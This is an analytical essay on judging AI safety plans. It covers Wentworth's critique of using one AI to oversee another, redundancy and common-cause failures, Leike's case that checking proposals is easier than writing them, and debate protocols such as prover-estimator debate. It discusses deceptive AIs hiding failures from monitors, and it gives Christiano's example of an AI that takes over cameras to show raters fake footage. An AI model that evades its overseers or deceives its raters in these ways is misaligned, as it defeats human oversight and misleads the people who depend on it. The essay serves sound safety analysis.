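| Average number of unforeseen faults (m) | c = 5% | c = 20% | c = 50% | c = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 3 | 14% | 45% | 78% | 95% |
| 10 | 39% | 86% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With an average of three unforeseen faults, a plan has a 95% chance of failing if every fault is fatal, and a 14% chance if only one fault in twenty is.

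Finding and repairing flaws lowers m but usually leaves c unchanged. Reviewers would have to find 95% of the faults to cut the chance of failure from 95% to 14% by repairs alone. The first round of NIST's post-quantum competition caught at most about two-thirds of the flawed ciphers. Finding and repairing two-thirds of the faults in a completely brittle plan would lower m from 3 to 1, but the plan would still have a 63% chance of failing. A dependable way to stop the monsters, whatever the reason for stopping them, lowers c, so it also protects the city against faults that no reviewer would have found.

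A review that finds no faults is more reassuring when the plan isn't brittle. Suppose a plan is expected to contain 3 faults, and a reviewer with a 50% chance of noticing each one, independently, notices none. The expected number of faults falls to 1.5. If every fault is fatal, as in a brittle plan, the chance of failure drops from 95% to 78%, but if only one in twenty is fatal, it drops from 14% to 7%.

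These figures assume that the mayor knows c. If designers say that c is low because the plan has an off switch, someone has to check the switch, which can also have unforeseen faults. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the switch doesn't work, in which case every fault is fatal, and that c is 5% if it does work. With three faults on average, the chance of failure is 22%, compared with 14% if the switch were certain to work.

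Brittleness is different from complexity, though people easily confuse them. A climber hanging from a single rope has a very simple but brittle plan. The internet is extremely complicated, yet traffic can usually take another route when a cable breaks. Simplifying a plan is likely to lower m, since there is less to go wrong, but it may not change c.

A plan can also lack a guarantee without being brittle. The plan with a 14% chance of failing has no guarantee, and the mayor may reject it, but most single faults won't ruin it. Not all pessimists about AI demand certainty. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on why alignment is so difficult, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he isn't asking for provable alignment, or for absolute certainty that an AI won't kill everyone, so replying that nothing in life is certain doesn't address his complaint.

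### Reliable machines made of unreliable parts

Wentworth took the Godzilla comparison from a comic essay by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a hardware designer reads that software could correct the errors of unreliable chips. The designer thinks this is like asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla. Several commenters under *Godzilla Strategies* pointed out that engineers routinely and successfully correct the errors of unreliable hardware. Many servers have memory that corrects a single wrong bit and detects two. Data centres store several copies of a file so they can recover it when a disk fails. If each of three copies independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

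In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a commenter who had worked at Google for several years gave the most detailed account of how to build a reliable system from unreliable machines. The machines check one another's work, and known algorithms always give the right answer unless too many machines fail at once in a coordinated way. Engineers who know from long experience how often a machine fails can choose a group large enough to be as reliable as they like. But the commenter didn't claim that this works the first time. New systems always turn out to have failure modes that nobody had thought of, and the engineers then have more work to do. Google can tolerate that because it loses only some time and data in an early failure. The mayor in Wentworth's essay can't learn how often monsters fail in the same way, because a failure would destroy Tokyo.

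Wentworth replied that error correction rests on information theory, a branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming helped to found and that engineers have tested thoroughly in practice. He said he would be far more optimistic about using one AI to oversee another if alignment had an equally solid theory.

Another commenter's more basic reply was that these methods assume failures are random and mostly independent. Even disks don't fail quite independently, since those from one batch tend to wear out together, and rebuilding the data after one fails strains the rest. A checksum, a short number computed from a file, will almost certainly no longer match if random damage changes the file, but it gives no protection against a person who alters the file on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. An AI that wants to get around its overseers would be more like that person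 than like a worn disk.

Extra copies also don't protect against design mistakes. Entropic Thoughts, a blog about software and statistics, gives the example of a standby database that takes over if the main one breaks. If a programming error corrupts the data, the system copies the corruption to the standby. A backup also doesn't help much if the damage is done before it takes over. An advice column in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, discusses watchdogs, which are programs that restart another program when it seems to be stuck. Restarting carries little risk if the program can safely repeat its work from the beginning, but it can't undo damage that has already been done.

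Brooker (2019), a software engineer, lists four conditions for redundancy to make a system more available. The added complexity must reduce availability by less than the redundancy increases it. The system must also be able to run with some parts out of action, tell reliably which parts are healthy, and return to full strength afterwards. Data centres can usually meet these conditions. Telling which parts are healthy is particularly hard in the AI schemes that worry Wentworth, because people would be asking one AI they can't check whether another is healthy.

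### Adding more safeguards

A safety plan can use many safeguards instead of a single overseer. A commenter on *Godzilla Strategies* imagined hundreds or thousands of them, each of which might work only in a small fraction of cases. Some would look inside an AI for signs that it was working out how to break into computers, and others would watch for unusual use of computing power. The commenter argued that adding safeguards makes it less likely that all of them will fail at once, as long as they don't fail on exactly the same occasions.

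Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. But if a single fault defeats all three 2% of the time, they fail together at least once in 50 times, or at least 20 times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. One example is the fire at Browns Ferry, which damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Testing the safeguards separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would still fail 10% of the time. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because all four would still fail together at least 2% of the time.

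Another commenter calculated the risk from an AI with a monitor by multiplying the AI's chance of failing by the monitor's. This is correct only if the monitor's figure is its chance of failing when the AI has already failed. If the AI goes wrong 5% of the time and the monitor misses 10% of problems in ordinary tests, multiplying gives a risk of 0.5%. But if an AI that has gone wrong tries to hide it, and the monitor misses 60% of those cases, the risk is 3%.

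Wentworth thinks that AI monitors would have a lot in common. If training changed how an AI thinks, detectors built for its old way of thinking could all stop working at the same time, even if the AI wasn't trying to deceive anyone. He also points out that adding safeguards reduces risk only if the safeguards themselves can't cause a failure.

The commenter who proposed many safeguards answered this last point by suggesting that an overseer could have only one possible action, sending a signal that shuts the other AI off. This is like cutting off Godzilla's limbs and tying him to Mega-Godzilla with his jaws around the larger monster's neck. If he fails to bite, the city is no worse off than it would be without him. The commenter admitted that repeated training might teach the new AI to evade its overseers, and that people might overestimate the protection overseers provide and become more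 reckless.

This seems a good answer to the claim that an AI overseer must be another monster on the loose. Wentworth replied that he was mainly objecting to plans that rely primarily on one AI to save people from another. He thinks such a plan might have a decent chance if people had excellent tools for seeing what goes on inside an AI, but that those tools would provide nearly all the safety and would work about as well without the protecting AI. So the two disagree more about how far to rely on an extra safeguard than about whether it can help.

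Defence in depth is the engineering practice of using several layers of protection so that no single failure causes a disaster. It lowers c, but it can also hide the loss of a layer. Brooker (2014), discussing a talk by the safety researcher Richard Cook, warns that such a system can become much less safe before any accident happens. After repeated success, people come to believe their safety margin is too cautious and start to use it up.

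Suppose three independent layers face one dangerous event a month, and each lets 10% of such events through. An accident should happen about once every 83 years. If one layer stops working without anyone noticing, the rate rises to about once every eight years, but the chance of a year without an accident only falls from 99% to 89%. Such a year is therefore very weak evidence that all three layers are working rather than two, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. People need to test each layer separately for its own faults, and all of them together for causes that could disable several at once.

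### Rival monsters and a chain of policemen

A commenter on *Godzilla Strategies* objected that weak parties often do well when strong ones compete. Customers get better treatment from rival companies than from a monopoly, and small states do better when several great powers want their support. The commenter also thought the choice was between one double-size monster and two rivals of ordinary size, rather than whether to add a second monster to the first, as Wentworth had assumed. With two rivals, people could offer their help to whichever treated them better.

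Wentworth answered that people in a fight between monsters are like a fly, and their help is worth too little for a monster to watch where it steps. He expects people to be in that position soon after AI systems reach human level, because copying a trained AI is cheap. Another commenter added that competition between the powerful can also make them exploit the weak more ruthlessly. Customers and voters benefit from rivalry because the rivals need their money and votes. The objection therefore holds only while people still have something the rivals need. It is a better argument for using rival AIs while they are still fairly weak than for relying on them later.

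A different proposal begins with a Tokyo policeman, who isn't a monster and whom people can understand. He helps train a slightly more powerful policeman, who trains another, and so on until, with luck, one is powerful enough to deal with Mega-Godzilla and still does what people want. Wentworth imagined a chain of 100 creatures, each trying to control the next, and said that someone must have thought the original plan was too simple. The proposer replied that many interlinked chains could let the city survive the failure of a single link, just as it survives some corrupt police officers.

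If each of the 100 links has a 99% chance of holding, the whole chain has only a 37% chance. With two officers at every link, either of whom is enough, the chain's chance rises to 99% if they fail independently. But if a common cause defeats both officers at a link 0.1% of the time, the chain's chance drops to about 90%. Interlinking helps a lot, but it doesn't remove common causes of failure, and the risk from them adds up over a long chain.

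The chain has another advantage that these numbers leave out. The proposer suggested that a trustworthy policeman halfway along might report that the next one really would be a Godzilla and that he didn't know how to prevent it. People could then stop. A plan that can stop halfway is less brittle than a single leap, provided that the policeman can recognise the danger and people listen to him. (Small steps can also provide evidence about the steps to come.)

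### Whether the argument condemns aeroplanes

A commenter in the same discussion complained that this reasoning would condemn every aeroplane too. Wentworth replied that some ways of dealing with Godzilla would be much less brittle. People would have many fallback options, he said, if they knew in detail what enrages Godzilla, what puts him to sleep and how tests on small lizards carry over to him. The commenter thought that this contradicted the essay's advice to dismiss clever schemes. Wentworth said that he distinguished between clever methods for controlling something people understand and those for controlling something they don't, and admitted that this distinction was not explained in the essay.

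Given that distinction, the argument doesn't imply that aeroplanes are unsafe, because most faults in an airliner aren't fatal. An airliner can fly with one engine out and glide for some distance with none, and the crew can often land early. Designers also understand fairly well how it behaves when a part fails.

Air France Flight 447 shows that this protection has limits. The aircraft's airspeed probes were all of the same kind, and ice crystals probably blocked them at about the same time. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall from which they never recovered, although the speed readings came back within about a minute. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, Lock (2025) cites the accident to question whether reliable electronics can make a whole system reliable when people are part of it. Other crews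 had lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and landed safely, so the fault's c was low, though not zero.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar conclusion from real accidents long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that small faults in separate parts can combine in ways that nobody expected and that operators can't understand in time. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little chance for anyone to step in. Roughly, interactive complexity raises m and tight coupling raises c.

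His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

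Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents. In 1966, part of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit after a piece of metal came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The metal was part of a safety feature that the designers had added late in the project. The accident is a real example of Wentworth's point that a safeguard can increase the chance of failure.

One group of critics, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared their view with Perrow's, using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found enough close calls to side mostly with Perrow,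 though none had led to an accidental nuclear war. The carriers do show that people can lower c in a complex system, but their crews practise the same operations thousands of times and can learn from the loss of one aircraft, while a city that summons Godzilla once doesn't get that practice.

Andrew Hopkins argued that Perrow's theory explained few accidents, and that Perrow had defined complexity and coupling too loosely for anyone to test it. He doubted that it explained even Three Mile Island. In 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. Some engineers at the company that had designed both reactors recognised the danger, but their warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island. If Hopkins is right, better management could have prevented the accident by passing on the warning.

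Even if Perrow is right, his conclusion is weaker than Wentworth's. He argued that a serious accident will happen eventually in some such system, which can be true even if most nuclear plants run for decades without one. Wentworth has to show that the plan would fail the first time people depend on it.

### Which premise matters more

Most people in these arguments accept that something unforeseen will go wrong when people try something very new. They disagree about whether it will be fatal, which makes more difference to the result. If m, the expected number of unforeseen faults, is only 1, a completely brittle plan still has a 63% chance of failing. If m is 10 but only one fault in twenty is fatal, the chance of failing is 39%. Someone very unsure how many faults to expect can still learn a lot by finding out how many the plan could survive.

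Wentworth argues that people wouldn't notice failures, but he hasn't measured c. His argument is convincing for a plan in which an AI's word is people's only evidence that all is well. It is much less convincing when the overseer can only press an off switch and the plan has other, quite different ways of noticing trouble. The mayor should ask who would notice if each part failed, how they would know without relying on that part, and what they could still do about it.

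Even a very brittle plan might be better than no plan. When a commenter asked whether Godzilla fighting Mega-Godzilla wasn't better than Mega-Godzilla unopposed, Wentworth answered that Tokyo would be destroyed either way. Another commenter replied that the mayor should compare the chances of destruction with and without Godzilla, because looking only at what happens if the plan fails ignores the chance that it works. This reply is correct, since if Mega-Godzilla is certain to destroy the city when unopposed, a plan that fails 95% of the time is worth trying unless there is a better one.

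That makes the alternatives important. *Utilizing AI for Alignment* records an exchange between Eli, who is relatively optimistic about Godzilla strategies, and John, who is less so. They agree on why they differ. Eli thinks it is not crazy to expect AI systems that aren't yet dangerous to do 90% or more of the research, though he considers this less than 50% likely. He is also more pessimistic than John about the other strategies. Neither opinion is about whether Godzilla plans are brittle, and someone could share Eli's preference for such a plan while expecting it to fail.

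## Whether checking a plan is easier than designing one

If AI systems do most of the alignment research, as Eli thought they might, people will have to judge many proposals they didn't write. Some researchers expect judging proposals to be much easier than writing them. If a competent reviewer can easily recognise a bad plan, then d is high, and a review that finds no flaws gives the mayor good evidence that the plan is safe.

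### Leike's case

In *alignment mvp* (2022), Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, wrote that he finds it a lot easier to judge whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one. The title refers to a "minimal viable product", the simplest version of a product that is still useful. For Leike, this is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. He suggested that a future language model could produce 100 ideas, or a million, and people could pick out the best. He added that if people can't judge proposals even with help from AI, they won't adopt good proposals from human researchers either.

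Later that year, he gave more reasons in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies judge their employees' work in far less time than the work takes. Most computer scientists also believe there is a large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but slow to find.

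His example closest to safety plans is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet review committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of papers, roughly the conference's usual rate, would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree to accept a paper because both missed the same flaw. In the *British Medical Journal* experiments, referees reported less than a third of the serious errors.

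Leike himself lists exceptions. Shoppers can't judge nutritional supplements without a laboratory, and many supplements don't contain what the label claims. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He also warns that work made to deceive may be much harder to judge. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in another AI just by controlling the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. He thinks that when reviewers can't safely run a suspicious program, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

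### What ciphers show

In a discussion of Leike's first essay, one commenter expected the opposite problem from the one Leike described, that people would too easily convince others a bad proposal was good, because informal arguments can look good and hide flaws. The commenter thought formal arguments wouldn't help much, since someone would still have to argue informally that the formal definitions capture what people care about, and cited the history of philosophy and cryptography. The commenter also asked how people would know when it was safe to stop looking for flaws and "hit the run button", even if they had learned to distrust persuasive arguments.

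Another commenter replied that there was "basically no question that recognizing good cryptosystems is easier than generating them", and said the same of formal definitions, attacks on ciphers, and arguments that a definition is inadequate. The commenter acknowledged that people make mistakes, but argued that many of the failures in cryptography involved fairly obvious gaps, and that cheap AI labour would have made it worthwhile to look for something better.

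The sceptic answered with the example of the cipher AES. Before anyone could design it, cryptographers had to learn how to recognise a good cipher, for instance by discovering differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes to a message affect its encrypted form. The sceptic guessed that designing AES took about a tenth as much effort as acquiring that knowledge. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure, and if somebody worked out how to prove a cipher secure, finding a good one might be trivial by comparison. The sceptic also thought that cryptography was easier than alignment, and that philosophy might be a better analogy.

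These two commenters compared different things. One asked whether people who already understand ciphers find it easier to judge a cipher than to design one. The other included the effort of learning to understand them, which is the larger part of the work for a new kind of plan because nobody has done it yet. Neither comparison determines d. Checking a plan could take a hundredth of the effort of designing it and still miss half the flaws. NIST's first round of public review, for example, missed more than a third of the flawed ciphers.

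Leike joined the discussion and considered a stronger claim, that people would hardly ever accept a bad alignment proposal. He thought this was probably false. He also said accepting bad proposals matters much more than rejecting good ones, because people can generate more proposals with more computing power.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 proposals, ten of them sound, and the reviewer wrongly rejects half of the sound ones. If the reviewer catches 90% of the flawed proposals, five sound proposals and 99 flawed ones get through, so an approved proposal has only a 5% chance of being sound. If the reviewer catches 99.9%, five sound proposals and about one flawed one get through, and the chance rises to 83%. Rejecting good proposals does little harm here, but a reviewer looking for a few good proposals among a thousand needs to catch nearly all the flawed ones.

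A third commenter objected that selecting proposals that look good to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. The commenter argued that, of all possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals, far more would be bad than good. The defender of easy evaluation replied that this reasoning applies equally to proposals by humans and ignores the reviewer's skill. The objector answered that human authors know how they arrived at their ideas and can trust the process as well as the result.

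Counting possible documents can't settle whether checking a plan is easier than designing one, because neither people nor AI systems write by picking documents at random. But searching many proposals for the most convincing one is still dangerous. If one flawed proposal in 100,000 is misleading enough to fool an expert, a reviewer who reads ten proposals will probably never see one, but someone who searches a million will probably find several.

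### Confirming, finding and ruling out

Checking a plan can mean at least three things: confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out, finding a flaw without help, or establishing that the plan has no flaws.

A reviewer checking the claim that 1,022,117 is a prime number can refute it with a single division if told that 1,009 divides it exactly. Without this hint, the reviewer could try each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The first 168 primes leave a remainder, and the 169th is 1,009, so a reviewer who stopped after 100 divisions would have found no divisor. To establish by the same method that a nearby number is prime, the reviewer would have to try all 169 primes.

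The difference becomes enormous with larger numbers. A computer can check a proposed factor of a 600-digit number almost instantly. If the number is the product of two large random primes, nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, and the RSA cipher relies on this.

Leike's argument from computer science supports only the claim that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has found it. The problems he has in mind belong to a class called NP, in which every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. "Does this plan have a flaw?" can be a question of this kind, with the flaw itself as the proof. But most computer scientists believe that for many such questions, a "no" answer has no short proof. So it may be hard to show that a plan is sound, even if every flaw would be obvious once pointed out.

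Flaws can sometimes be ruled out easily. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number is almost certainly prime. If the number isn't prime, each round of the test has at least a 75% chance of exposing it, so the chance that it passes 20 rounds is less than one in a trillion. Finding nothing is strong evidence here because mathematicians have proved the 75% minimum and each round makes a fresh random choice. Someone reviewing a complicated safety proposal has no such proof of how likely they are to find a flaw.

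Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, uses computer code to illustrate the difference between finding a flaw and confirming one. If a language model points out a possible bug, he can check it much more easily than he could have found it, though he acknowledges that some bugs may remain. He hopes that AI will find flaws and people will confirm them.

Some evidence supports this hope. Leike describes an experiment in which people who read a language model's critiques of summaries found 50% more flaws than people who didn't. After Claude's attack on HAWK, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, a post on a cryptography blog, concluded that AI systems can now combine existing results into real new attacks without detailed human intervention. Making attacks easier to find should raise d for anyone who uses these tools. But when the AI finds nothing, the person has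 nothing to confirm and needs to know the AI's own d. Leike admits that it quickly becomes hard to know when to trust an assistant.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike is more optimistic about alignment than before, partly because there are now ways to measure progress in several areas of the field. He also expects people to understand the work of an AI researcher that is only about as good as they are. But he reports little progress on overseeing "hard fuzzy tasks", meaning difficult work with no clear measure of success, despite much of a year's research. He says alignment research is one of these tasks.

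That is plausible, but a reader can understand a piece of work and still miss its flaws. Specialists could read HAWK's specification for two years before anyone found the attack. A reader of Leike's essay argued that human scientists catch one another's errors because they work independently and make different mistakes, whereas copies of one AI model would tend to make the same ones. Neither problem requires the AI to be actively working against people, and *can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay about how Leike's plan might fail, starts with evaluation problems of this kind.

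### An argument that is wrong somewhere

AI debate is meant to make flaws easier to find by giving one AI a reason to look for them. One debater defends an answer, and the other attacks a part of it. They keep narrowing the disagreement until it is small enough for a human to judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a software example. The critic says a function returns the wrong value, and the defender traces through it step by step. The critic disputes a step that relies on a software library, and the defender cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation is for a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is in use, without needing to understand the whole program.

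This works only if the critic knows which part to attack. The obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, arises when the critic doesn't. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can tell which one is wrong. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in experiments on debate.

Suppose, for example, that a debater claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. The debater and a critic can both run the Miller–Rabin test and see that the number isn't prime, so they know that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false. But the critic can't say which without finding a factor, and nobody knows how to do that.

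The same thing could happen with a safety argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong, with every step equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step then has a 99.9% chance of being right, but the conclusion is unsupported because it depends on all of them. A judge who checks 20 steps thoroughly has only a 2% chance of finding the error. If all 20 are right, the likelihood ratio favouring a sound argument over one with a single error is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the error.

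A critic who knows that the conclusion is false may still struggle to say which step is wrong, because the defender can truthfully reply that any step the critic names is almost certainly right.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate in which the critic doesn't need to find the faulty step. The prover, Alice, breaks her answer into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, estimates how likely each claim is to be true and how the claims depend on one another. Alice then chooses one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats.

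Alice earns points if she bets correctly on the direction of Bob's error, and she earns more when the error is bigger. In the early rounds, her bet is settled by comparing Bob's estimate for the claim with his new estimates for its parts. In the last round, his estimate is compared with a human's judgement. The stakes grow from round to round, so Bob can't gain by lying early and becoming honest later.

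In a simplified one-round version, Bob can reply to the 1,000-step argument by saying that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 99.9% chance of being right. These claims are consistent, and they imply that the argument fails. Suppose Alice picks a step at random and bets that 99.9% is too low. She gains 0.001 points if the step is right, which happens 999 times in 1,000, and loses 0.999 points if it is wrong, so on average she gains nothing. To gain on average, she would have to know more than Bob about where the error is, which she doesn't in an obfuscated argument.

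The paper proves that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she knows the answers to all the smaller claims and can divide the problem in a suitably stable way. It also proves that, for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that prevents her from gaining much, on average, by giving wrong answers. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more if each claim has only a few parts. The extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts, which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

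Both results assume that people can judge the smallest claims correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also need a second assumption to conclude that training will produce a truthful Alice. They assume that training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice settles on a strategy, Bob responds as well as he can, and Alice can't do better with a different strategy. Even then, Alice may answer a small share of questions wrongly.

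The requirement of stability matters most for safety plans. Under this requirement, if each smaller answer has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. When a conclusion depends on all 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each step can mean a 100% chance that some step is wrong. Bob can give the same estimates whether or not such a long argument is sound, so the debate can't distinguish sound arguments from unsound ones and rejects both. This protects people from hidden errors, but an honest Alice whose only argument is a long chain will lose.

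An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's six authors found the mistake and fixed it, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition.

### A proven chance of catching an error

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol that is simpler and offers stronger guarantees. It considers a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must either be wrong or not support it, so Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a 26% chance of finding one of Alice's errors. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob's chance might be only 2%.

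In the protocol, Bob first calculates how sensitive Alice's conclusion is to errors in its parts. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks one part at random, favoring the parts that matter more, and the debate moves to that part. If Alice's original claim is false, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another false claim. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, a single debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching her, and 293 repetitions catch her with at least 99% probability. If each claim splits into 99 parts, a complete check would cover 970,299 of the smallest claims.

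This kind of review of a complicated argument has a proven lower limit on d, whatever Alice does. Bob doesn't need to be able to recognise an error, because a human judges the final claim. The limit holds for every individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only a good average. The limit still depends on people judging the smallest claims correctly, and on everyone agreeing at the start on a valid rule for combining the answers.

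Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. For the argument with 1,000 essential steps, their formula implies that to be right 99% of the time, whether or not the argument is sound, a checker must check at least 980 steps. Checking fewer would require an argument with a different structure, in which several pieces of evidence support each conclusion, so that it still holds if a few of them are wrong. Such an argument is hard to provide for a brittle plan.

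The theorems don't show how well real AI systems would follow these rules. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments with debate-inspired setups as some evidence that debate helps certain limited AI judges check the work of other AI systems.

### Building a proposal and then breaking it

Some researchers make the search for flaws part of designing a plan. In *My research methodology* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes alternating between thinking of a way to train a safe AI and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He counts it as a failure if the AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it, or if the method is too costly to compete with unsafe ones. He wants a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible story is enough for him to reject a method, even if nobody has demonstrated the failure and he isn't sure it would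 ever happen.

In one of Christiano's examples, people train an AI by watching predicted videos of the results of its plans and rating how good they look. The AI comes to understand the world better than the people rating it. It finds a plan that takes control of the cameras in a way they can't recognise and shows them fake footage that looks better than any real outcome. Christiano adds details to stories like this to see whether they still make sense.

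Checking the stories as well as the methods reduces false alarms, because some stories turn out to be unrealistic. He once imagined an AI that predicted everything by simulating the physical world in fine detail, then noticed that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. He replaced this with a more realistic version in which the AI uses a simpler but unfamiliar model of the world, and the original problem came back.

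Christiano guessed that he had a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of failure. At best, he expects convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing to find a plausible failure story", not a proof that the method is safe. He says experiments could still reveal failures nobody had anticipated.

How much evidence those years would provide depends on how good the storytellers are. A story only has to be plausible, so they will reject many methods that would have worked, but the low standard should also raise d. Suppose they reject 80% of sound methods and 99% of flawed ones. If they can't find a story against a new method, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.01 = 20, which would raise confidence that the method is sound from 20% to 83%. If they reject only 90% of flawed methods, the ratio is 2, and confidence rises only to 33%.

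Christiano finds it easier to describe how a method could fail as the method becomes more precise, so when he can't think of a failure, he fills in more details and tries again. Failing to find a flaw in a rough sketch is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than failing to find one in a method that is ready to build.

The storytellers' success against earlier methods shows that they can find some kinds of flaw. But each new method is meant to avoid the failures they have already described, so it has the same problem as the cipher that Schneier's client kept repairing. Christiano partly corrects for this by looking for a story that would defeat a whole class of methods, including ones he hasn't worked out yet. If he still can't find a story against a precise method, his next step is to build it and see how it works in practice.

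## Weighing an intuition against a detailed argument

Christiano rejects a method once someone can tell a plausible story about how it would fail. Wentworth goes further and argues that a reviewer can be right to expect failure without being able to say how it would happen. In his example, he thinks the mayor of Tokyo should trust that intuition even when clever researchers have an answer to every objection.

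An intuition that something is flawed is sometimes right. Babbage, for example, sensed a way to break his own cipher before he could say what it was. But a reviewer with such an intuition still needs to know how far to trust it and how far to trust the argument on the other side. Both are evidence, and each has a likelihood ratio, as does a review that finds no flaws.

### What an advocate's argument is worth

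A plan's designers want it approved. They have usually thought about it for longer than the reviewer, and they choose what goes into the document. If they are capable, they will probably produce a convincing argument whether or not the plan is sound. Suppose designers could produce one for 95% of sound plans and 80% of flawed plans. A convincing argument then has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.2, so a reviewer who was 20% confident that the plan is sound should become only 23% confident after reading it.

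Designers can present a flawed security argument honestly. The teams that designed the 33 broken ciphers in NIST's competition presumably believed theirs. Designers who notice a gap in their reasoning will usually work on it until they can no longer see one, and only then show the argument to a reviewer.

An argument is stronger evidence if it includes something the designers of a flawed plan would have struggled to supply, such as a surprising prediction published before the test that confirmed it. If only 20% of flawed plans could have such an argument, the likelihood ratio is 4.75 and confidence rises from 20% to 54%. Reviewers should therefore look for the parts of the document that would have been hard to write if the plan were bad.

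The discount applies only to what the reviewer takes on trust. A reviewer who has checked every step of a mathematical proof has no reason to care who wrote it or why. The discount also applies to critics' arguments, because critics are advocates too. Someone known for predicting disasters will probably have a fluent argument against the next plan, however good the plan is.

### When a feeling is worth something

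A reviewer's sense that a plan will fail is evidence if they have it more often about flawed plans than about sound ones. A reviewer who feels uneasy about 60% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones should divide the odds that a plan is sound by six when they feel uneasy about it. If those rates were 90% and 80%, the reviewer should divide the odds by only about 1.1.

If the first of these reviewers starts at 50% and then reads an ordinary convincing argument, with a ratio of 1.2, the plan has a 17% chance of being sound given both the argument and the reviewer's unease. With the better argument, the chance is 44%. This calculation assumes that the unease is not already part of the starting estimate, which is often doubtful. A reviewer who sets a low prior because summoning Godzilla is alarming, and then lowers it again because of the same alarm, has counted the alarm twice.

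Hardly anyone has measured how well their own unease predicts failure, but psychologists have some idea of when such feelings are likely to be accurate. Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and others whose intuition works well. They spent several years looking for where they disagreed, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that they mostly agreed.

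One of their examples supports Wentworth. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell which infants were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses couldn't explain to researchers how they did it. The researchers then questioned them closely about particular cases and identified a range of signs, some not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a doctor who demanded a textbook reason might have overruled a nurse who was right.

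Kahneman and Klein accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's account of such cases. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and the expert recognises what is going on without knowing how. This can work only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses see many sick infants and soon find out which ones were infected. People who forecast political events decades ahead have neither reliable cues nor quick feedback, and in Philip Tetlock's long study of such forecasts, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

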